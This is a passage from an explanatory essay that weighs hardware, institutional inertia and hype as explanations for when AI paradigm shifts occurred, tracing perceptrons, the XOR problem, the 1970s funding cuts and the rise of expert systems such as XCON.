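# Hardware, institutional inertia and hype as causes of the timing of AI paradigm shifts

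## What a paradigm shift in AI is, and three explanations of its timing

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have changed their dominant method several times since the 1950s. For the first few decades, most wrote programs that reasoned with explicit rules. Programs that found statistical patterns in data took over around the 1990s, and since about 2012 researchers have mainly used deep learning, which trains large networks of simple connected units. Such a change is called a paradigm shift, a term from the philosophy of science.

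Deep learning was widely adopted only decades after its key ideas were developed, and MIT Technology Review has called the age of those ideas the peculiar thing about it. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates most of the necessary algorithms to between 1963 and 1989, and their wide acceptance to about three decades later. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) asks why neural networks took fifty years from their first appearance to become dominant. The usual answers are that computers were too slow, that researchers and their institutions were slow to accept new ideas, or that funding rose and fell with hype.

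### Rules, networks and the cost of training

Symbolic AI, the mainstream approach from the 1960s to the mid-1980s, builds programs from explicit symbols and hand-written rules of inference. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023) gives the example of a medical rule that links excess bilirubin, a pigment in the blood, to high pallor. When a patient looked unusually pale, the program applied the rule and proposed excess bilirubin as the cause. Programs that held a specialist's knowledge in this form were called expert systems. Extracting the rules from experts and writing them down could take years, and the systems became brittle as they grew.

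A neural network starts without rules. It has many simple units, each of which computes a weighted average of the numbers it receives and passes on a result. The weights, or parameters, are the strengths of the connections between units. To recognise a handwritten digit, a network takes in the brightness of each pixel and outputs a probability for each of the ten digits. Its weights are random at first, and training adjusts them, example by example, until the right digit gets a high probability. This approach is also called connectionism.

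Networks with several layers of units can do much more than networks with one, but in the 1960s nobody knew how to train them efficiently, because changing a weight in the middle affects the output in complicated ways. Backpropagation solves this problem by computing how the error at the output would change if each weight changed slightly. It starts with the weights in the last layer, then uses the chain rule of calculus to work back through the earlier layers. If *E* is the error and *w* a weight, backpropagation finds ∂*E*/∂*w*, and training replaces *w* with *w* − η·∂*E*/∂*w*, where η is a small step size. The computer repeats this for thousands or billions of examples.

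Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a network, counted in FLOP (single floating-point operations, such as one multiplication). In a simple network that uses each connection once per example, the forward pass takes about two FLOP per connection and the backward pass about four. The total therefore grows with the size of the network times the number of examples, so a network a thousand times larger, trained on ten times as many examples, needs about ten thousand times the compute. Most of these operations can be done at the same time, so a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that performs many simple operations in parallel, completes them far faster than an ordinary processor.

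### Kuhn's paradigms and AI

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, made the word "paradigm" famous in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that he used the word in both a broad and a narrow sense. In the broad sense, a paradigm is the whole set of theories, values, instruments and techniques that a scientific community is committed to. In the narrow sense, it is an exemplar, a solved problem so impressive that other scientists model their own work on it. In normal periods, scientists solve puzzles within the paradigm without testing it, and they ignore awkward results or explain them away if they can. Confidence fails only when especially troublesome results accumulate, and a revolution follows if a rival paradigm then takes over. Scientists have no rule for when to switch, partly because the rival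 camps disagree about which problems matter. Kuhn did not consider this conservatism a fault, because he thought normal science could make progress only with strong shared commitments.

It is unclear how well Kuhn's account fits AI. He was writing about the natural sciences and, according to a Routledge guide to his book, did not see the same pattern even in the social sciences. Unlike natural scientists, who describe what exists, AI researchers mostly try to build something. Dhar nevertheless finds an exemplar for each period of AI, from the if-then rule to the deep neural network.

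Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, use a more careful term for deep learning, "model-type". A model-type is neither a theory nor a set of hypotheses, so no experiment can refute it, but it still functions much like a paradigm. Researchers committed to a model-type choose problems that might extend its reach, and when it fails they can blame a shortage of data or compute instead of the model-type. Dotan and Milli argue that after 2012 the field began to judge methods under conditions of plentiful data and compute, where deep learning does best, so the shift was not simply a discovery that deep learning was better. A result that looks decisive today may therefore have looked like a curiosity by the standards of its own year, which matters for any claim that researchers ignored good evidence.

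Shifts also differ in depth. Giunti and Garavaglia (2026), in *The Transformer Paradigm*, describe the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, as a new paradigm only in a "limited but substantive Kuhnian sense", because it gave researchers a new exemplar without a complete break from deep learning. Economists use a related concept, which Dosi (1982), in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, framed around the productive problems that firms face. Firms and researchers can change paradigms at different times, so the definition used here covers only researchers. A paradigm in AI is the set of methods, problems and standards of success that most AI researchers share at a given time, and a paradigm shift is the replacement of one such set by another, regardless of what companies are buying.

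The main candidates since the 1950s, not all of which clearly meet that definition, are these:

| Period | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1958–1980 | The perceptron, an early neural network, drew wide attention and then lost ground to symbolic AI |
| 1980–1993 | Expert systems rose and fell, along with Lisp machines, the specialised computers that ran them |
| Late 1980s–1990s | Methods that learn from data displaced hand-written rules |
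| 1986–2012 | Multi-layer neural networks went from the best-known paper on backpropagation to victory in a major image-recognition contest |
| 2014–2023 | Transformers, first published in 2017, displaced recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time |
| Since 2022 | Language models learned to work through intermediate steps before they answer, during an investment boom in generative AI |

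### Four dates

A method's lag is the time between its first publication and its acceptance as dominant. Both dates are open to argument, and the method's first convincing demonstration and its adoption by industry are separate milestones.

Sources differ on when backpropagation was first published. Hooker dates it to 1963. In his survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of deep learning, credits the first explicit and efficient version to Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 master's thesis. He credits the first application to neural networks to a 1981 paper by Paul Werbos. The version that most researchers read came in 1986, from David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. Hinton agreed, in an interview quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), that many people had invented the method before him. If acceptance came in 2012,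 the lag is 49 years from 1963, 42 from 1970, 31 from 1981 and 26 from 1986. The later dates are a fairer test of whether AI researchers were slow, since nobody can fault them for overlooking a thesis that did not mention neural networks.

The remaining dates do not come in a fixed order. The convolutional network, for example, is a design that applies the same small feature detector all over an image. Hooker dates the design to 1982 and its combination with backpropagation, by Yann LeCun and colleagues, to 1989. By the mid-1990s banks were using LeCun's system to read cheques, and at one point it read more than a tenth of all cheques deposited in the United States, according to a history quoted in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. An industry was therefore paying for a working system, yet according to Hinton's lecture slides, *Introduction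 to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, people in machine learning had largely given up on backpropagation by the 1990s.

Researchers accepted neural networks in general only after September 2012, when a convolutional network called AlexNet won the annual contest on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. It misclassified 16.4% of the images, about ten percentage points fewer than the runner-up. AlexNet was the only deep learning entry that year, but Dotan and Milli report that nearly all entries used deep learning by 2014. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, treat 2013 as the first year of the paradigm shift. Within months of the contest, Google bought the AlexNet makers' company for $44 million. Industry had already been using neural networks for one narrow job for well over a decade before researchers accepted them. It adopted them for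 nearly everything else afterwards.

These dates help distinguish the explanations. A hardware shortage should mainly cause a delay between publication and a convincing demonstration, while reluctance among researchers should cause a delay after the demonstration. Money could lengthen or shorten either delay.

### Hardware

Hooker's term "hardware lottery" describes when an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better. If hardware determined when a shift happened, anyone with a rare and powerful machine should have got the idea to work early, and the field should have followed once compute became cheap enough.

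Thinking Machines, an American company, built a massively parallel computer in the 1980s, and users tried neural networks on it. One of the company's founders recalls, in an oral history on Web of Stories, that it was still thousands of times too slow to make them really work. This agrees with the hardware explanation, but it also shows how hard that explanation can be to test. If even the best machine of the decade was that slow, nobody could have run the experiment. A proper test needs an estimate of the compute that the idea required, and a machine that had it. Small problems make such a test possible because they need less compute. A network that looked at a window of perhaps 100 pixels needed far fewer connections than one that took in a whole photograph, and Communications of the ACM gives this as the reason early convolutional networks succeeded on weak computers.

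Leech and colleagues estimate that the cost of the relevant computations fell by a factor of trillions over fifty years. Because that decline was so long and steady, almost any development in AI came after a fall in price. Anyone who explains a shift's timing by the price of compute therefore has to name a threshold and show that the shift came soon after the price crossed it. Heavy spending on compute after the shift is not evidence for this explanation. OpenAI researchers, whose figures Dotan and Milli reproduce, found that the compute used in leading training runs doubled about every two years before 2012 and roughly every three and a half months in the years just after. Much of that faster growth seems to be a result of the shift.

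### Inertia

If inertia caused the delay, there should be good results that researchers ignored. This is what we would expect from Kuhn's account, and Bao and colleagues describe how it happens. Experts who made their names under the old paradigm sit on conference committees and demand more evidence for claims that contradict what they know. Funding agencies adapt even more slowly because their panels and grant cycles run on longer schedules. The delay should also be uneven, with those most invested in the old methods moving last. Bao and colleagues do find that previously successful researchers adapted more slowly to deep learning.

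It is hard to decide what counts as a good result. LeCun's cheque reader worked, but he and others got poor results on larger and more complex images, so a researcher who was unimpressed in 1998 was not obviously wrong. A better case for inertia would be a neglected result that beat the established methods on a task their own supporters cared about. Schmidhuber's group won four computer-vision contests with deep networks between May 2011 and September 2012, but none of these wins had nearly as much effect as ImageNet. That looks like inertia, but it accounts for only about sixteen months of a lag that lasted decades. Showing that inertia explains more of the lag would require strong results from the 1990s or early 2000s that reviewers rejected.

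### Hype

In a hype cycle, expectations and funding rise beyond what a technology delivers, then fall when it disappoints. Periods when funding and interest in AI fall sharply are called AI winters. If hype determined the timing of paradigm shifts, methods should lose researchers after funding falls and regain them after it returns, regardless of the state of the hardware or the evidence.

Backpropagation may be a small example. Werbos suggested using it for neural networks in 1974 but published only in 1981, "probably because of the AI winter", according to a doctoral thesis, *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018). That explanation is the thesis author's guess. AlexNet suggests the opposite, because Google's money came after the result. Motives matter as well as dates. Cutting a method's funding because promised products failed to appear is part of a hype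 cycle, whereas cutting it because expert reviewers think the method hopeless is inertia, and the two can look identical in a budget.

### Missing data and missing ideas

Two rival explanations need none of these causes. The field may have lacked enough training data, or the published ideas may have been incomplete. Hinton's slides list four things that were wrong with backpropagation in 1986: the labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, researchers set the initial weights badly, and they used the wrong mathematical function inside each unit. The first fault concerns data, the second hardware, and the last two missing ideas. Hinton also says that everyone drew the wrong conclusions about why the method had failed. Inertia could therefore still have played a part, since researchers can go on believing a false diagnosis after the problem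 has been fixed. If deep networks could not work until all four faults were fixed, the date of the breakthrough depends on which was fixed last, and evidence that hardware was necessary does not show that it caused the timing.

If data explains the timing of the shift, neural networks should have succeeded early wherever large labelled datasets existed, and the shift should have followed new datasets more closely than new chips. ImageNet, published in 2009 with 14 million images, fits this explanation well. But a 2012 contest run by the drug company Merck fits it badly, because Hinton's students won with deep learning on what Markoff (2012) described in the *New York Times* as a relatively small set of data.

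A more direct way to test whether missing ideas caused the delay is to train a network from the 1990s, with its original settings, on modern chips and a modern dataset. If it does nearly as well as AlexNet, the later tricks were secondary. Opinions differ on the likely result. Understanding AI finds few architectural differences between AlexNet and LeCun's networks of the 1990s apart from size. A network LeCun described in 1998 had about 60,000 parameters, while AlexNet had 60 million. Leech and colleagues consider hardware alone "obviously an incomplete explanation" and point to many other innovations behind the breakthrough. One was a simpler function inside each unit, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. It needs no special chip or extra data, and many researchers regard it as essential to the revival of neural networks.

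## Perceptrons and the disputed AI winter, 1958–1980

In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, presented a learning machine called the perceptron to the press in Washington. The Office of Naval Research, which funded the work, took part in the announcement, and an Oklahoma newspaper reported a "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy". The dates do not support either part of the usual account of what happened next very well. According to that account, the approach died in 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *Perceptrons*, a book on what such machines could not do, and an AI winter followed in the 1970s as governments withdrew funding.

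### How a perceptron learns

*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes Rosenblatt's first large machine, the Mark I, which had a "retina" of 400 input points in a 20 by 20 grid. The retina fed 512 association units, each wired to at most 40 of the points, and these fed eight output units. The wiring between the retina and the association units was fixed. Training changed only the weights between the association units and the output units, which is why researchers now call this a single-layer network.

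An output unit adds up the weights of the active association units and fires if the total exceeds a threshold, θ. Let *x* be the state of one association unit (1 if active, 0 if not), *w* its weight, *y* the output and *t* the correct answer. After each example, the learning rule replaces *w* with *w* + (*t* − *y*)·*x*, and θ with θ − (*t* − *y*). If the output is correct, nothing changes. If the unit failed to fire when it should have, the weight of every active association unit goes up by 1 and the threshold goes down by 1, which brings the unit closer to firing the next time it gets the same input. If it fired when it should not have, those weights go down by 1 and the threshold goes up by 1.

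Rosenblatt showed that this procedure finds a correct set of weights after a finite number of corrections, if one exists. Minsky, who had been at school with Rosenblatt and quarrelled with him at conferences, later said he had not believed the claim at first. Once he accepted it, he began to worry about cases where no correct set exists.

### The XOR problem

The simplest such case is exclusive-or (XOR), a function of two inputs that should output 1 if exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. Suppose a single unit with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and threshold θ could compute it. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the unit must not fire, so θ cannot be less than 0. With only one input on, the unit must fire, so *w*₁ > θ and *w*₂ > θ. Adding these gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2θ, which is at least θ because θ is not negative. The unit therefore fires when both inputs are on, which is wrong. No choice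 of weights avoids this, so the learning rule keeps adjusting the weights forever.

When the four input cases of exclusive-or (XOR) are plotted with one input on each axis, the two that should give 1 lie at opposite corners of a square, and no straight line separates them from the other two. A single unit can compute only functions for which such a line (or, with more inputs, a flat surface) exists. It can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions of two inputs, but only 1,882 of the 65,536 possible functions of four inputs.

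Adding one "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. In the network below, each input connects to both the output and the hidden unit with weight 1, and the hidden unit connects to the output with weight −2.

| Inputs | Hidden unit (fires above 1.5) | Total at the output | Output (fires above 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
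| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

These weights are easy to set by hand but hard for a machine to learn. Rosenblatt's rule compares a unit's output with the correct answer, but the training examples give a correct answer only for the output unit, not for the hidden unit. Researchers knew this well before 1969. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used XOR to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks and wrote that extra layers could compute any function, but that nobody had found a general way to train them.

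### What Minsky and Papert proved

Rosenblatt's machine might still be able to compute XOR, because one of its 512 association units could happen to be connected to both relevant points and serve as the hidden unit. Minsky and Papert therefore asked how much of the retina the association units would need to be connected to. They defined the order of a perceptron as the largest number of retina points connected to any one association unit. A low-order perceptron combines many small, local observations, which was supposed to be the design's appeal.

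Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron cannot do some tasks if each of its association units is connected to only part of the retina. One is parity, which means deciding whether the number of active points is odd or even. For two points, this is XOR. On a retina of any size, computing parity requires at least one association unit connected to every point.

Another is connectedness, or deciding whether the active points form one figure or several. For a retina of 100 by 100 points, Minsky and Papert found that some association units would each have to take input from many hundreds of points. They also gave a simpler proof for perceptrons whose association units each cover only a small circle. It uses four long figures that are identical in the middle and differ only at their ends, which are too far apart for any one unit to cover both. The first figure is in two pieces. Changing either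 end joins them, but changing both ends leaves the figure in two pieces again. To classify the first three figures correctly, each change alone must push the output unit's total over the threshold. Making both changes pushes the total higher still, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the fourth figure as connected. The argument is the same as the one for XOR, with the figure's two ends as the inputs.

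Minsky and Papert pointed out that an ordinary computer can solve both problems with a short program and little memory. This made perceptrons look worse than symbolic AI.

All these theorems concern networks with one layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert thought that extending the perceptron to more layers would prove "sterile", but they had no proof. They called this an intuitive judgement and presented the matter as a question for research.

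### Who gave up, and when

In 1989, Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved. Two of the three American projects he studied had dropped neural networks by about 1966, three years before *Perceptrons* came out. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University built a machine called the Madaline and spent years looking for a way to train its second layer. Widrow says they never found one, and he names this failure as the main reason he stopped. He moved to adaptive antennas, which learn to ignore interference. His training rule for single units worked very well there and later went into telephone modems.

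Charles Rosen, who worked on the Minos machine at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), told Olazaran that his group never managed to train more than one layer of weights automatically, and that everybody knew this was the critical problem. The group was also running out of money. It hired one of Minsky's former students to teach it LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI, and began work on a mobile robot called Shakey.

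Rosenblatt kept working on the perceptron and was well aware of its limits. In a 1962 book he listed fifteen unsolved problems, including how to train earlier layers and how to separate a figure from its background. The second is close to Minsky and Papert's connectedness problem. He also admitted that a perceptron trained on a square at the left of its retina could not recognise the same square at the right.

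Minsky and Papert's arguments may still have done damage before 1969. Minsky had been making them in public since the late 1950s, and he and Papert began work on the book around 1963. Minsky told Olazaran that neural network researchers were trying to get money for bigger machines although they seemed to be going nowhere. Olazaran quotes Papert admitting to "some hostility in the energy behind the research". Papert (1988) mocked the standard history of connectionism as a fairy tale in which he had been given a part.

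In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran argues that a set of theorems about single-layer networks came to be read as proof that the whole approach was finished because symbolic AI had by then become an established discipline. In his account, its leaders and control over resources gave Minsky and Papert's reading its authority. Specialists could still interpret the results differently, but few people were left to defend other interpretations, and challenging a mathematical study that had taken years to write would have required a lot of work.

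Olazaran's account is persuasive about how the book was received but less so about why research stopped. He works in a tradition that treats technical superiority as a result of controversy, never as the reason one side wins. Yet his own witnesses give a technical reason for leaving the field, and some of them, including Widrow, had no obvious motive to flatter Minsky. They were recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, but Hawkins, Rosenblatt and Nils Nilsson of SRI had all described the same obstacle in print between 1961 and 1965. A missing idea therefore explains the collapse of the mid-1960s better than institutional inertia does. Inertia becomes a better explanation for the later period, when a conjecture about multi-layer networks became accepted opinion.

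### Thirty years at one MIPS

The roboticist Hans Moravec makes the strongest case that slow hardware held back AI in this period, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He found that a typical AI program had about 1 million instructions per second (MIPS) of computing power in both 1960 and 1990, although general computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold between those years.

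AI researchers kept buying cheaper machines, so more of them had computers, but the power available to each stayed roughly the same. In the late 1950s they used some of the largest computers in existence. In the 1960s they paid a few million dollars for medium-sized ones, and for most of the 1970s they used the PDP-10, which ran at just under 1 MIPS. A workstation of about that speed cost $10,000 by the mid-1980s, and a personal computer that matched it cost $1,000 by 1990. In the 1990s the speed available to each program began to double every year, and programs that read text and recognised speech soon became practical as a result.

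Moravec's best evidence is chess. Computer companies lent chess programmers their fastest machines for publicity, and chess programs improved steadily throughout the supposed freeze. One beat the world champion in 1997.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) raised two objections to Moravec's argument. If progress depends on the speed of the typical researcher's computer, funders could have sped up progress by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it depends on the fastest computer available to anyone in AI, Moravec had not shown that this computer's speed stood still. Hanson also pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because these fields seemed to need so much computing. They had instead chosen problems they thought were held back by a lack of knowledge, and Moravec's examples provide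 little evidence about those problems.

Moravec conceded that giving a few people enormous computing power would only expose other bottlenecks. As for the fastest machines, he replied that AI researchers had never had the money for a supercomputer, and that the specialised parallel computers some laboratories did receive were hard to use. In 1992 he got only about 40 MIPS from a machine with 4,096 processors, when his desktop computer already gave him 20.

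Besides price, Moravec attributed the freeze to the attitude of John McCarthy, a founder of AI, who did not believe that more computing power was necessary and passed this view on to generations of students. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that in the early 1970s the PDP-10 was hopelessly slow even for simple stereo vision, while McCarthy, his adviser, was writing that existing computers were adequate and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec already disagreed in 1978, when he estimated in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that computers were a million times less powerful than the nervous systems they were meant to match. The freeze was therefore partly due to inertia, because some of the people who might have asked for faster machines saw no need for them.

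The hardware argument holds only in part for neural networks. Moravec observed that at 1 MIPS hand-crafted programs give the best results, while at around 100 MIPS programs have so many adjustable settings that learning beats hand-tuning. Programs for reading printed text went through this change. In the late 1980s, on 10-MIPS machines, programmers still designed most of the feature detectors by hand, and trainable versions appeared once computers passed 100 MIPS. Slow machines would therefore have favoured symbolic AI even if nobody had been prejudiced against neural networks, which is an example of the hardware lottery.

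But computers were fast enough to train a small network with a hidden unit. The XOR network in the table has seven adjustable numbers, counting its two thresholds. At about six operations per number for each example, 10,000 passes through the four examples take less than two million operations. A 1-MIPS computer could have done that in seconds, or at worst a few minutes. In 1965, Widrow's group lacked a procedure for training such a network. Rosenblatt also thought that training earlier layers needed a theoretical solution, although he expected simulations to help. If someone had found one, computer speed would have limited what it could do, and the hardware explanation would apply much better to the years that followed.

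### The cuts of 1966 to 1974

The funding explanation rests on three episodes, which affected different people.

The first was the end of American support for machine translation. In 1966 ALPAC, a panel of scientists whose sponsors were the CIA, the Pentagon and the National Science Foundation, reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. The loss of funding that followed was a disaster for translation research, but it had nothing to do with perceptrons.

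In Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to review AI, and published his report in 1973. He approved of practical automation and of computer models of the brain, but opposed work that claimed to unite the two, such as building general-purpose robots. He argued that its methods worked only on small problems, because the number of possibilities a program has to search grows explosively with the size of the task. British support for AI then fell sharply. But Lighthill's main targets were robotics and language programs, and a researcher who used neural networks to study the brain could have quoted him in support.

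Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, writes in Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh. He adds that nobody has shown how an attack on that laboratory could have caused an international collapse.

The third episode, in the United States, had different causes. Haigh repeats a report that over half of the world's spending on AI in the 1960s came from one Pentagon office, the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). Most of that money went to MIT and Stanford, without formal competition or promised results. During the Vietnam War, Congress grew worried about military influence on universities and restricted the agency to work with a direct military purpose. Haigh dates the law to 1973, while other accounts start with the Mansfield Amendment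 of 1969. If the earlier date is right, the American restrictions began before Lighthill wrote his report. In 1974 the agency, by then renamed DARPA, cancelled a speech-recognition contract worth $3 million a year.

These cuts came too late to explain the fall of the perceptron. Widrow's group and SRI left neural network research around 1965 and 1966, when ARPA was at its most generous. SRI obtained ARPA money for its robot soon after its neural network funding ran out.

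Disappointed hype is not a much better explanation. Rosenblatt's critics accused him of extravagant claims, but symbolic AI researchers made them too. Herbert Simon, one of their leaders, predicted in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human job in an organisation within "much less than 25 years". In 1970 a breathless *Life* magazine article about SRI's robot Shakey attributed to Minsky a prediction of human-level intelligence in three to eight years, which he denied making. Olazaran suspects that the publicity helped SRI raise money. If exaggerated claims had caused the decline of perceptron research, symbolic AI should have suffered as well.

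### A growing field without neural networks

Haigh doubts that the 1970s were a winter. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. ACM's total membership grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven ACM members belonged to SIGART. Haigh also used Google's Ngram Viewer, which counts phrases in a large collection of printed texts. References to "artificial intelligence" stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, usually remembered as a golden age, and then rose steadily from 1970 to 1980.

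Neither measure tracks funding. Joining an interest group costs little, and some members worked in other fields and thought AI might be useful to them. Haigh presents the figures as a first step, but they are enough to show that interest in AI did not collapse, and an AI winter in the usual sense requires a fall in both funding and interest. He accepts that the few large laboratories that depended on ARPA may have suffered. Their researchers gave most of the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, which could explain why AI researchers remember a bad decade.

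Neural networks had little place in this growth. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a later column in Communications of the ACM, Haigh examines how universities taught AI. He counted seven textbooks published between 1971 and 1977, whose eight authors all had degrees from MIT or Stanford. Minsky had supervised three of them. The most widely used textbook, published in 1977 by Patrick Winston of MIT, never mentions connectionism, although Winston specialised in machine learning and computer vision. Elaine Rich gave it two sentences in her 1983 textbook, writing of attempts to learn from random networks that "none of them have met with any degree of success". Nilsson, who had worked on Minos, wrote another leading textbook, published in 1980.

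These books reached a rapidly growing audience. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 in 1980–81. When ACM revised its model curriculum in 1978, it recommended an AI course on knowledge representation, search and system architecture. A student could take that course and read the standard book without learning that neural networks existed.

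A general shortage of money cannot explain why neural networks disappeared from AI teaching, because it would have held back every kind of AI, and the field as a whole grew. Something must have worked against neural networks in particular. The most likely causes are the missing training method and the influence of a few symbolic AI laboratories.

Selective funding could still have mattered. Rosen recalled that selling the Shakey project to ARPA took up to two years, partly because some of the people he had to convince disliked perceptrons and knew his group's background. That is one man's recollection, and neither Olazaran nor Haigh breaks down grants by method, so it is hard to tell whether funders rejected good proposals for neural networks or researchers had stopped writing them. The textbooks appeared after the main groups had left, so they are better evidence of how the exclusion lasted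 than of how it began.

The missing training method, backpropagation, arrived soon afterwards, but nobody suggested using it for neural networks until Werbos in 1974. By then Widrow was working on adaptive filters, SRI had spent years on robots, and Rosenblatt had died in a 1971 boating accident.

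## Expert systems and Lisp machines, 1980–1993

At the start of the 1980s, almost every AI textbook took the symbolic approach, and symbolic AI soon gained its first large commercial market. Silver, Becker and Grüninger recall that the first conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in 1980, drew 400 researchers to a corner of a university campus. The 1987 conference involved more than 6,700 people. Much of the new interest was in expert systems and the Lisp machines built to run them. By the early 1990s both markets had collapsed. Haigh, who doubts that AI had a winter in the 1970s, calls this collapse the real AI winter.

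### Rules and the people who wrote them

Early AI researchers hoped that a general method of reasoning could solve almost any problem given the relevant facts. During the 1970s, many of them decided that a program also needed a lot of background knowledge. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University applied this idea to narrow professional tasks. His first system, Dendral, inferred the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements, and a later one, Mycin, diagnosed blood infections.

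An expert system keeps its knowledge, a set of rules, separate from the inference engine, the program that applies them. Each rule lists conditions and the actions to take when all of them hold. With forward chaining, the engine starts from the known facts and applies rules until none fits. With backward chaining, it starts from a possible conclusion, such as a particular infection, and looks for facts that would establish it. Mycin's engine contained no medical knowledge, so Feigenbaum's group could reuse it with rules from another field. Companies later sold such empty engines as "shells".

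A knowledge engineer interviewed specialists, drafted the rules and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer followed the chain of rules that had led to it and asked the specialist what to change. Feigenbaum maintained that a program with a few hundred carefully chosen rules could make decisions as well as a skilled professional.

### XCON

The expert system that did most to popularize the technology belonged to the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC let customers choose the individual parts of their VAX computers. A typical order had about 90 parts, from a catalogue of 420, and someone had to check that they worked together, add whatever was missing and draw diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machine. DEC had failed several times to automate this work with ordinary programs. In December 1978 John McDermott, a computer scientist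 at Carnegie Mellon University, began work on R1, a rule-based program for the task that was also known as XCON.

John McDermott's *R1* (1980) gives examples of the program's rules. In simplified form, one rule says that if the program is fitting modules into a cabinet, the next module is a terminal interface with no panel space yet, and a suitable rack has enough free slots, then the program should check whether panel space is available. On each cycle, the engine compares the rules with a working memory that describes the current state of the order, and applies one of the rules whose conditions hold. This changes the working memory, so different rules fit on the next cycle. An average order took 1,056 rule applications and two and a half minutes of computing time.

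On average, three different rules could follow each of XCON's rules, so a program that explored every possibility would face about 3.5 billion routes (3²⁰) after 20 steps. XCON almost never had to explore, because the conditions in its rules were specific enough to pick out a correct next step. For this one task, at least, replacing search with expert knowledge answered Lighthill's objection about the explosion of possibilities.

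The version of June 1980 had 772 rules, of which 480 were about configuring computers. The rest held more general knowledge that the program needed to use those 480. Histories often count only the 480 when they give the size of the first release.

Getting the rules right took much longer than writing the first ones. McDermott recounts in *The Formative Years* (1981) that a prototype with about 250 rules, which could handle simple orders, took one person three months to build. DEC's experts then corrected its output for five months, and the number of rules tripled. In late 1979 six experts checked its work on 50 real orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, so DEC put it into regular use in January 1980. But 50 orders were far too small a sample of what customers might ask for, and between May and December factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. About a fifth of the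 reports were misunderstandings and another fifth came from errors in the input, so XCON was at fault in roughly a quarter of all orders.

XCON did improve. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that by 1986 the system had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving $25 million a year. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system together saved more than $40 million a year.

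The program also kept growing. After a rewrite cut it to about 500 rules, new demands and newly discovered gaps brought it to 850 by the end of 1980. By 1987 it had about 6,200 rules, many times Feigenbaum's few hundred, and about half of them changed every year, or some 60 a week. In 1980 DEC set up a group of 12 people to look after the program. By 1989, Haigh reports, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining the rules and infrastructure of its internal expert systems.

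XCON probably still saved DEC more than it cost. Even if each of those 59 people cost $150,000 a year, a high estimate for 1989, the total would have been about $9 million, far less than the claimed savings. But DEC could spread that cost over tens of thousands of orders. A company with a smaller problem would need many of the same skills and save much less.

### Money from Tokyo, Washington and Wall Street

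Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, cites estimates that around $1 billion was invested in expert systems in 1985. General Motors, IBM and other large firms built systems for their own use, while start-ups such as Teknowledge and IntelliCorp sold shells and consulting. Peter Hart, who worked on the robot Shakey before starting an expert system company, recalled that about one new venture appeared each week. Feigenbaum co-founded three such companies.

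Governments joined in because they were afraid of falling behind. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build computers for logical reasoning with ordinary-language interfaces. Feigenbaum campaigned in the United States to present the project as a major economic threat and called for a national programme on the scale of the space shuttle. Britain set up the Alvey programme and the European Community set up ESPRIT.

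DARPA launched its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and promised Congress direct military applications, including a self-driving vehicle. According to Haigh, the programme was based on the assumption that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use and needed only better hardware. DARPA therefore paid for new hardware as well, which makes the programme an unusually direct test of the idea that slow computers were holding AI back.

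One of the machines it supported was the Connection Machine, which Danny Hillis designed at MIT and his company, Thinking Machines, built in the mid-1980s. It had up to 65,536 very simple processors working at once. Hillis intended it for symbolic AI, with facts spread across the processors so that the machine could search them all together. A later model added hardware for numerical calculation, and scientists bought it to run simulations, but it was still far too slow for neural networks.

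### Computers built for Lisp

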